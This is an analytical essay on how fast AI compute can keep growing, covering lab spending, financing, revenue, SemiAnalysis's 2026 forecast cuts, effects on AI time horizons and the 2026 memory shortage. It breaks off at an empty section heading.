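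The largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year. If that continued, compute would grow by 1.7 × 1.4, or 2.4× a year. That is a reasonable guess at how fast the two labs' compute would grow once they could no longer outgrow the chip supply. You did not expect progress to stop at that point, since the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat.

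Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, with no sign of slowing so far. By Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Growth was uneven. Cloud spending rose only 2.7× from 2024 to 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, but the latest quarter's annual rate is almost six times the 2025 total.

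These dollar figures may overstate how fast compute is growing when chips are scarce, because buyers who need capacity at once tend to pay more for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which would be about half of Epoch AI's figure. Anthropic's filing also disclosed $895.4 billion of compute commitments. That would last 22 years at the current rate of about $40 billion a year, but two and a half years if spending kept growing 4× a year.

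OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown even if it can get all the chips it wants. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, recounts a Financial Times report on a July presentation in which OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It had told investors roughly $600 billion in February, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending starts there and grows steadily to total $856 billion over the five years, it grows only 1.65× a year. If it instead triples in 2027, as it did in 2026, it can then grow only about 1.2× a year. With chips improving 1.4× a year, compute would grow 2.3× a year in the first case and about 1.7× a year after 2027 in the second.

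OpenAI has raised its projection once this year and may raise it again. A company also has reasons not to show investors the largest budget it can imagine. But even the raised projection is far too low to continue the trend.

### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov reached a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028* from the cost of a single training system, before most of these figures existed. GPT-4's cluster in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI planned to use in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. The second system is about 160 times as fast, which is growth of 3.55× a year over four years.

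He attributed part of that growth to higher spending. He estimated that Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, compared with $4 billion to $5 billion for the largest systems of 2024, so the cost of a frontier system was growing about 2.35× a year. At that rate, a frontier system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought would require a transformative commercial success. Without that success, only the 1.4× annual growth from better chips would remain.

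On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4× a year is almost four times slower than 3.55×. Nesov calculated that training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and that at the slower rate the next factor of 2,000 would take until about 2050. This was his forecast for a scenario he didn't especially expect, in which reasoning training disappointed and nothing else replaced it.

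His readers mostly accepted the slowdown but disputed its size. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, cutting the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that a 60% saving is worth less than three years of growth at 1.4× per year. If the saving came before 2030, it would also sharpen the contrast between growth before then and growth in the following decades.

Another reader split the annual growth into three different factors: 1.35× from ch

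ips doing more per unit of area, 1.65× from higher AI chip production, and 1.5× from a single run using a larger share of those chips. That share can't grow forever, so the last factor must eventually fall to 1. After that, the reader guessed 1.2× for the chips and 1.3× for production, or about 1.56× a year. Nesov got nearly the same rate by assuming that investment would grow 1.1× a year rather than stop growing, and he moved his date from 2050 to 2045. He still expected a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower level.

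A third objection is that better chips also depend on chip spending, since Nvidia and its suppliers pay for research out of sales. If that spending levels off, the 1.4× improvement may fade as well. Nesov granted that this would deepen the slowdown, but he considered the long record of falling prices a better guide than any particular explanation of it.

### Revenue and debt since then

Revenue is the main change. Nesov assumed that a technology giant earns roughly $100 billion a year from something mildly useful to everyone, and thought the winning AI companies might level off at that amount if models did not get much better. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic alone had reached $65 billion, though it counts the full price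 of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

You and Bye were cautious about extrapolating this trend. Coding agents became widely useful in late 2025, and the jump in revenue may be a single wave of adoption, like the one that followed ChatGPT. The companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, so growth may also have slowed within the year. If revenue kept tripling annually, it would equal the present world economy in about six years.

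Borrowing has also been easier than was assumed in the argument. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion and asked for 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

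Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This seems right for the $140 billion system of 2028, since one company with little revenue has already raised a third of that sum. It is harder to judge whether financing would limit the $770 billion system. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028. If Broadcom took on as much risk per gigawatt as it did in this deal, up to $29 billion, it could owe about $580 billion in a bad enough year, and lenders would start to question whether it could cover that debt.

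Leasing weakens Nesov's argument, because the lab doesn't have to pay the whole price at once. Spread over five years, $770 billion comes to $154 billion a year before interest. If OpenAI's spending grows steadily and adds up to the projected $856 billion, it would reach about $370 billion in 2030. Such a system would take more than 40% of that year's budget, which would be an enormous bet but not an absurd one. The budget itself is more doubtful, because OpenAI expects revenue of only $350 billion in 2030. On these figures, compute growth in the late 2020s would drop to about 2.3× a year, a milder slowdown than Nesov's 1.4×.

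### What slower compute would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would affect AI ability, as measured by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. Time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

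Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which take compute *E*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, then, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, it follows that

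growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant too. Their main proposition is that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. They estimate ε at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long before any gain from better algorithms.

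Two straight lines over the same years don't show that one caused the other, since staff and revenue also grew. The causal claim comes from the model. As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family share the same algorithms. Log time horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. This supports a constant ε, but the comparison covers only two families, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the biggest models. It also doesn't test whether algorithms depend on compute.

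The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its historical rate, and that compute growth after 2030 continues at its 2029–2030 pace. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. Models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For an 80% time horizon of one month, the delay is seven years.

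Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. Suppose the growth rate of time horizon halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would reach one year later then arrives one year late, and one that it would reach four years later arrives four years late. The delays are longer still if ε shrinks as compute grows, as the leveling off may suggest. In that case, a 50% horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

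OpenAI's plans have changed since then, so those dates are only illustrative. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at almost the same rate, which allows a rough update. If research keeps its share of spending and compute grows 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months, then by their proposition time horizon would also double every ten months instead of every seven. If spending triples in 2027 and then nearly levels off, time horizon would double about every 16 months.

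A slowdown in compute growth would probably not slow AI progress right away. In the model, time horizon responds to compute immediately, apart from a short adjustment in algorithms. But one of Nesov's readers argued that developers take a while to learn to use a bigger cluster and to exhaust the ideas they can test on it. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the reader expected progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

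The most disputable assumption is that compute is the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI that give labor about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. With OpenAI's staff growing about 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding human researchers hardly changes the result.

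Research labor could offset a slowdown in compute growth if it grew much faster. If compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, the appendix's figures imply that research labor would have to grow almost 7× a year to keep time horizon on its old trend. No company can hire at that rate for long, so the extra labor could only come from AI systems that do the researchers' work.

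## Investor sentiment and the forecast cuts of November 2026

AI developers and cloud companies pay for chips long before the chips earn back their cost, so growth in compute depends on what lenders and shareholders expect. Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, and SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of global spending on accelerators in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion. It cut its forecast of the amount of silicon much less, because it also expects chips to become cheaper.

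### The revision of 13 November

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* tracks more than 85 accelerator products from 22 vendors. Its analysts use orders for wafers, packaging and memory to estimate how many of each the industry could build, then reconcile those estimates with a separate count of shipments. The firm sells the model to institutions, so public accounts of the revision are summaries by others. The fullest is 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). The earlier 2030 figure in the table comes from *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, and the other earlier figures are calculated from the percentage cuts.

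| Year | Earlier forecast ($ billion) | Revised forecast ($ billion) | Change | Yearly growth after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 392 | 392 | about 0 | |
| 2027 | 770 | 627 | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | 1,050 | 758 | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | 1,350 | 796 | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | 1,531 | 923 | −40% | 16% |

The main reasons for the cuts were slower revenue growth at the AI labs and tighter financing. SemiAnalysis measures the labs' growth by net new annualized revenue, the yearly value of the business they gain in a quarter minus what they lose. This fell in the third quarter, so SemiAnalysis lowered its revenue forecasts and then its forecasts of the labs' compute, until revenue could plausibly cover the cost. Lenders and shareholders had also grown warier of data centers, especially those without a contract from a hyperscaler (one of the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers).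 Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers after the midterm elections mattered less.

SemiAnalysis remained more optimistic about lab revenue than most analysts, but it cut its forecast because it reasoned that project funding depends on the market's average expectation. The revision therefore partly reflects what SemiAnalysis thinks other people expect, and a few good quarters could reverse it.

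The revision was also abrupt. On 19 October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, had dismissed an investor's guess that the industry would build only about 25 GW in 2027; SemiAnalysis's own forecast was 43 GW. The revision came 25 days later, and only 11 days after the previous release of the accelerator model. The day before the revision, the brokerage Bernstein had cited a consensus forecast of about $1.6 trillion for capital expenditure (capex) in 2028 and reported no change yet in demand for chips.

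SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts again in December. According to the Chinese financial website 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), it lowered its 2028 forecasts for spending from $758 billion to $590 billion and for new computing capacity outside China from 50.5 GW to 38 GW. OpenAI accounted for 6 GW of the reduction. SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI might struggle to pay its debts by 2028 and could become a net seller of compute, though a much stronger model could change that. It left its forecast for Anthropic unchanged.

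### Why chips fall less than dollars

Spending on accelerators equals the quantity sold times the price. Silicon area, the combined area of the processor dies excluding memory, is a useful measure of quantity. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of total area for 2026 to 2030 by 17%. Forecast spending over the same years fell 31%, based on the figures in the table. The average price per unit of area is therefore about 17% lower than in the earlier forecast.

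The gap is widest in 2030, when spending is 40% lower and area only 15% lower. That implies a 29% lower price per unit of area, which accounts for about two thirds of the spending cut on a logarithmic scale.

SemiAnalysis expects high-bandwidth memory to get cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the forecast for Broadcom's custom-chip revenue through 2030 fell 11% while the number of chips stayed the same, so that cut reflects only lower prices. The forecast for Nvidia's 2030 accelerator revenue fell 66%, because Nvidia is expected to lose sales as well as margin. It sells more than Broadcom does to small firms that rent out AI chips, and these firms now find it harder to borrow.

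Even after the cut, area grows 80% in 2028 while spending grows 21%, and area grows 57% in 2029 while spending grows 5%. In both years the price per unit of area falls by about a third.

Area is an imperfect guide to compute. SemiAnalysis also cut its forecast of power demand by about a third, and 456X Semi-AI attributes 60% of the reduction in 2030 to chips that draw less power than SemiAnalysis had assumed. Chips that draw less power often run more slowly, so forecast compute may have fallen by more than 17%. It would still have fallen by less than power demand, as long as the chips in the new forecast are more efficient than those in the old one.

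### From revenue to working chips

Most compute requires a chain of contracts before anyone can use it. A lab with growing sales signs a multi-year agreement with a cloud company. The cloud company, or a developer working for it, borrows against that agreement, secures land and power, constructs the building and orders chips. The chip designer in turn reserves wafers and memory. Once the chips arrive, installation takes another quarter or two, and a large training run takes two to four months more.

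A change in investor sentiment has little effect on the later steps, where the money is already committed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 40 campuses in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW, and most were more than half finished. Zitron (2026) reports in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that Nvidia has about $272 billion of commitments due by January 2028. This is why SemiAnalysis kept its 2026 forecast unchanged, cut 2027 by a fifth and made its deepest cuts for 2029 and 2030. The first models trained on noticeably less compute than planned would probably appear in late 2028 or 2029.

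The same lag applies to a recovery. If investors regained confidence only in 2029, much of the capacity they paid for would arrive after 2030.

The early links of the chain depend on very few customers. Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft earned about $34 billion from AI in its 2026 fiscal year, including $24.1 billion from OpenAI. Microsoft's capex that year was about $115 billion. OpenAI pays such bills partly with investors' money. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who argued that profits are highest among chip suppliers and last only as long as the least profitable companies, those nearest the end user, can increase revenue or raise capital.

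### Anthropic's filing

The best recent evidence on lab revenue comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results, which Nolan (2026) summarized for Fortune in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue was $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%.

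Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7× a year, but growth also slowed in dollars. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Without price cuts and discounts, higher usage would have brought in about $600 million more.

Anthropic's costs rose faster than its revenue. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented expensive compute at short notice. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding these charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

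AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that only $70 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is due within 12 months, close to its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay that amount twice without any sales revenue.

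The later years are harder to judge. Zitron reports that Anthropic cannot cancel more than $435 billion of the $895.4 billion total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. By these figures, Anthropic could still withdraw from up to half of what it has promised, so its commitments are a weaker guide to compute in 2030 than the $895.4 billion figure suggests.

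### Capital expenditure by the largest buyers

Tighter financing does more harm to companies that need outside money than to those that can pay from their own earnings. Most of the largest chip buyers are in the second group, and their spending had not fallen. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

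| Company | 2026 capex guidance in January ($ billion) | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft reduced its figure because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. The October total is almost three times what the four companies spent in 2024, which is growth of about 70% a year.

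The guidance also implies a pause in quarterly spending growth. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most about $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. By the end of October, they had given only qualitative guidance for 2027. Even without further quarterly growth, continuing at the third quarter's pace would bring their 2027 spending to about $840 billion, 15% more than in 2026. To raise capex another 70%, they would have to spend an average of $310 billion a quarter.

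One of the four may be preparing to retreat. 金融界 reports SemiAnalysis's view that Meta might cut its 2028 capex by nearly 40%.

### Can revenue pay for the chips?

Ed Zitron has made the most detailed case that AI revenue cannot pay for the planned data centers. In June 2026 he argued in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that AI needs more than $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030. He started from 190 GW of planned data centers, which would have about 140 GW for computing after cooling and other overheads. At a rent of $12.5 million a year per megawatt, the owners would need $1.75 trillion a year, or $875 billion if developers built only half of that capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, which he considers almost the only large customers, expected combined revenue of $358 billion in 2029.

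The multiplication is correct, and the capacity is not absurd. If the industry adds 30 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2027, as Dylan Patel expected, and then 38 GW a year, it will have added 194 GW by the end of 2030. The weak point is the rent, because Zitron applies a price from a period of scarcity to a market with several times as much supply. SemiAnalysis expects a surplus to push rents down, and owners may be able to recover what they paid at rents well below $12.5 million per megawatt.

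Calculating the required revenue from spending avoids having to estimate rent. In SemiAnalysis's November forecast, buyers spend $3.5 trillion on accelerators from 2026 to 2030. If an accelerator lasts five years, they must recover about $700 billion of that in 2030. Accelerators are perhaps half to two thirds of AI capex, so including buildings and other equipment could raise the amount to between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The lower end is more realistic because buildings last much longer than five years, but the range excludes electricity and wages.

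OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to cover all of this, because Google, Meta and others also use chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. If the two labs used half of the world's compute in 2030, their share would be $500 billion to $700 billion. Their combined annualized revenue was $105 billion in August 2026, and the table extends it to the end of 2030. The dollar amounts in the table are SemiAnalysis's figures for AI labs' net new revenue, which was $33 billion in the third quarter and is forecast to be $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. These figures may include smaller labs.

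| Growth in annualized revenue | Revenue at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| $20–25 billion added each quarter | $450–540 billion |
| $33 billion added each quarter | $680 billion |
| 1.5× a year | $610 billion |
| 2× a year | $2.1 trillion |

Whether the labs can comfortably pay for their compute depends on whether their revenue keeps growing by a constant percentage or a constant amount. An extra $20 billion to $25 billion in one quarter is growth of almost 20%, and at that rate revenue would double every year and meet even Zitron's target. If the labs only add the same amount every quarter, they can barely pay for their compute, with little or nothing left for staff and profit. SemiAnalysis has seen the quarterly increase shrink, from $35 billion in the second quarter to $33 billion in the third, which it attributes to falling prices and a nearly saturated market for AI coding.

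The companies' own plans lie between these cases. OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. Anthropic would need to grow only 1.5× to 1.6× a year from the third quarter of 2026 to reach that revenue. Together the two companies would have revenue of $700 billion to $800 billion, enough to cover their share of the compute.

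Zitron's record on revenue is also a reason to be cautious about his conclusion. In June he put the two labs' combined projected revenue for 2026 at about $60 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and Anthropic alone will reach about $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third.

His newer argument is about debts. In December he counted a little over $4.6 trillion of obligations. More than $3 trillion of that comes from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability and consists of about $1 trillion in leases that have not started and about $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts that companies must pay whether or not they use the service. He then added Anthropic's $895 billion and the $718 billion that OpenAI owes to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. His total probably counts some data centers twice. When OpenAI promises to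 rent a site from Oracle, and Oracle promises to lease it from a developer, the total includes both obligations for the same site.

But the overlap also means that a failure could spread. Oracle would still owe its lease payments if OpenAI stopped paying. Zitron cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the future revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract. This seems to me the stronger part of his case, since one of the two companies could fail even if total revenue were sufficient.

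After a default, other users would rent the same chips for less, as theCUBE Research implies when it argues that the bubble will burst if scarcity ends before cash flow catches up. New orders would fall, because companies have little reason to borrow to build capacity that is available cheaply secondhand.

### How far forecasts have missed

Forecasts of AI spending have been wrong by large factors, and until recently most were too low. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia forecast a market of $286 billion in 2030. SemiAnalysis puts spending in 2026 at $392 billion, 37% more than Omdia forecast for 2030. SemiAnalysis's reduced forecast for 2030 is more than three times Omdia's, though the two firms may define the market somewhat differently.

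Forecasts for the whole chip industry were no more accurate. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, recalls a 2022 forecast that semiconductor sales would reach $1 trillion in 2030, a level they reached about four years early. theCUBE Research cites an industry forecast of $1.51 trillion for 2026.

In 11 days, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for 2030 by $608 billion, more than the world is spending on accelerators in 2026. In December it lowered its forecast for 2028 by 22% but apparently raised the one for 2027 from $627 billion to $726 billion. No one can yet tell whether the original forecast was too high. But SemiAnalysis is a careful firm, and if it can revise its forecasts this much in a month, its 2030 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

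### What flat spending from 2027 would mean

Suppose spending on accelerators stops growing after 2027, when the trend gives 83 million H100-equivalents of new capacity and a total stock of 137 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, flat spending still adds 116 million H100-equivalents in 2028, 163 million in 2029 and 228 million in 2030, bringing the stock to about 640 million. If new capacity instead kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock would reach 2.2 billion.

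If spending stayed flat, the world would have 30% of the compute that the trend line projects for 2030, but still nearly five times as much as at the end of 2027. The trend line reaches that stock of 640 million around September 2029, so flat spending would delay it by about 16 months.

Prices could fall faster than that. SemiAnalysis's November figures imply that in 2028 and 2029 a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much silicon area as it did the year before. If compute per unit of area also grows by 1.35 times a year, as one of Nesov's readers estimated, compute per dollar doubles every year. Part of this gain would come from falling profit margins, which cannot fall indefinitely, so 2× is best treated as an upper estimate. The table applies both rates to several spending paths and assumes that no chips are retired.

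| Spending on accelerators after 2027 | Stock at end of 2030 at 1.4× per dollar (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at 2× per dollar | Largest run at 1.4× (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's November growth rates | 820 | 1,740 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Flat | 640 | 1,300 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Down 19% in 2028, then flat | 550 | 1,080 | 8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Halved in 2028, then flat | 390 | 720 | 6 × 10²⁸ |

The 19% drop matches SemiAnalysis's December forecast for 2028. The last column assumes that the largest run still uses 2.5% of the stock for 90 days, at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. Flat spending would then allow almost exactly the 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projects for 2030, and halved spending would allow more than half of that.

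This condition is easier to meet than most discussion of a bubble suggests, but a developer would still have to put 16 million H100-equivalents into one model while investors were refusing to fund growth. A developer short of money might well prefer to rent the chips out.

Flat spending would limit compute more after 2030. The stock of compute would grow only about 1.5× in 2030, and its growth would then decline toward 1.4× a year.

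## Chip supply and the memory shortage of 2026

How much compute AI companies get for their money depends on how many chips factories can make and what they charge. Memory and packaging were the scarcest inputs in 2026, the same two that worried Epoch AI in its 2024 feasibility study. Memory prices rose so much that cloud companies spent part of their budget growth on more expensive chips rather than on a larger number of chips.

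### From wafer to rack

TSMC makes nearly all the silicon wafers used for accelerators, whether the design comes from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new manufacturing process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. Adding a factory for an existing process is much quicker. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometer plant in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned volume, but it is now adding 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting older equipment. It expects its capacity for the newer 2-nanometer process to more than double in 2027.

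TSMC expects its total sales to grow 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its accelerator revenue is growing faster. In January the company forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year for five years, and in July Wei said only that the outlook had become stronger. If each dollar of accelerator revenue provided 1.4× as much compute as the year before, new capacity would grow about 2.2× a year, slightly below the recent rate of 2.5×.

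TSMC began 2026 with a capex budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, raised it to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. On average, analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC builds less capacity than its customers ask for. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, believes that each customer reports its needs honestly, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check that American data centers will be ready for the chips.

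The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking chips of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. These companies cannot add capacity quickly because a new cleanroom takes several years to reach large-scale production, according to GII Research's summary of TrendForce research. Until then, manufacturers can only upgrade their processes and bring construction forward slightly.

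TSMC also dominates the next step, advanced packaging, where its planned expansion of 60% a year was not enough. "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," Wei said in July. He welcomed a competing technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC is allocating 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, to packaging, testing and mask-making combined. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now produces some with five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. A larger package holds more processors and memory but takes up more of the packaging lines.

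Finally, manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards and connect them in racks. One analyst on TSMC's October call said networking lasers were in short supply, along with HBM, packaging and the insulating film used beneath the chips. Problems at this stage reportedly delayed Kyber, Nvidia's next rack system, by more than a year, to 2028. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that suppliers could hardly make the rack's central circuit board without defects. Nvidia also canceled the version of its Rubin Ultra chip with four processor dies, leaving one with two dies and about half the computing performance.

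These setbacks probably reduce the world's total compute only slightly. A chip with half the dies uses about half the silicon, and Nvidia plans to sell more racks in the existing format. The loss is greater for work that needs many closely connected chips, because Nvidia has postponed a key chip-linking technology by a full generation.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments doubled in computing power in the third quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose about 65% to roughly 800,000. Four such quarters would supply 8 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of what the whole industry added in 2025, though the jump may partly reflect the timing of deliveries. Google and Nvidia draw on the same supply of wafers, memory and packaging, so when one has a product delay, the other can use some of the capacity. Total supply therefore depends more on those shared inputs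 than on any single product.

### How AI demand raised memory prices

At the end of 2024, few people expected a memory shortage. Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%* reported that TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected DRAM prices to fall 8% to 13% in the following quarter, or up to 5% with HBM included. Buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers in May 2025, when Nvidia opened negotiations for its 2026 memory and early offers were well below 2025 prices.

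The memory market tightened in the third quarter of 2025. Companies installed more AI servers than expected, and the large cloud providers began to stockpile DDR5, the standard memory for ordinary servers, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. In October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%. DRAM revenue rose 29.4% that quarter, to $53.6 billion. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that cloud companies were buying almost every kind of memory because running AI models for users, unlike training them, requires many general-purpose servers alongside the accelerators.

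HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factory space. Manufacturers set HBM prices once a year, so the prices agreed in the weak market of 2025 stayed in force while other prices rose. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that some ordinary server memory soon became more profitable than HBM, and GII Research's summary notes that some manufacturers moved capacity from HBM to DDR5. AI companies' demand for server memory was therefore reducing the supply of memory for accelerators, at least until manufacturers could negotiate higher HBM prices for 2027.

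Memory prices had risen sharply by late 2026. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market on 27 November, or $3.77 per gigabit, and the older DDR4 cost $5.34 per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest and most complex type of DRAM, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the memory in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

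The shortage first hurt buyers with little bargaining power. In November 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that PC makers, smartphone brands and makers of company servers were running down their inventories while suppliers hoarded chips. The price of one older type of smartphone memory rose by at least 70% to 75% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Press Center*. Phone and PC makers had to choose between raising prices and putting less memory in each device.

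The large cloud companies could pay for memory, but it used up much of their budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage would account for 47% of their capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that total capex would grow 50% in 2027. If so, their spending on memory would more than double in 2027 and their spending on everything else would fall 9%. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecast that spending on accelerators will grow 60% in 2027, even though accelerators contain a lot of memory. The 68% looks too high, particularly as TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of the memory market. But memory's rising share still matters when inferring compute from capex, because budgets can grow by half while the number of chips grows much less.

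### When the shortage might end

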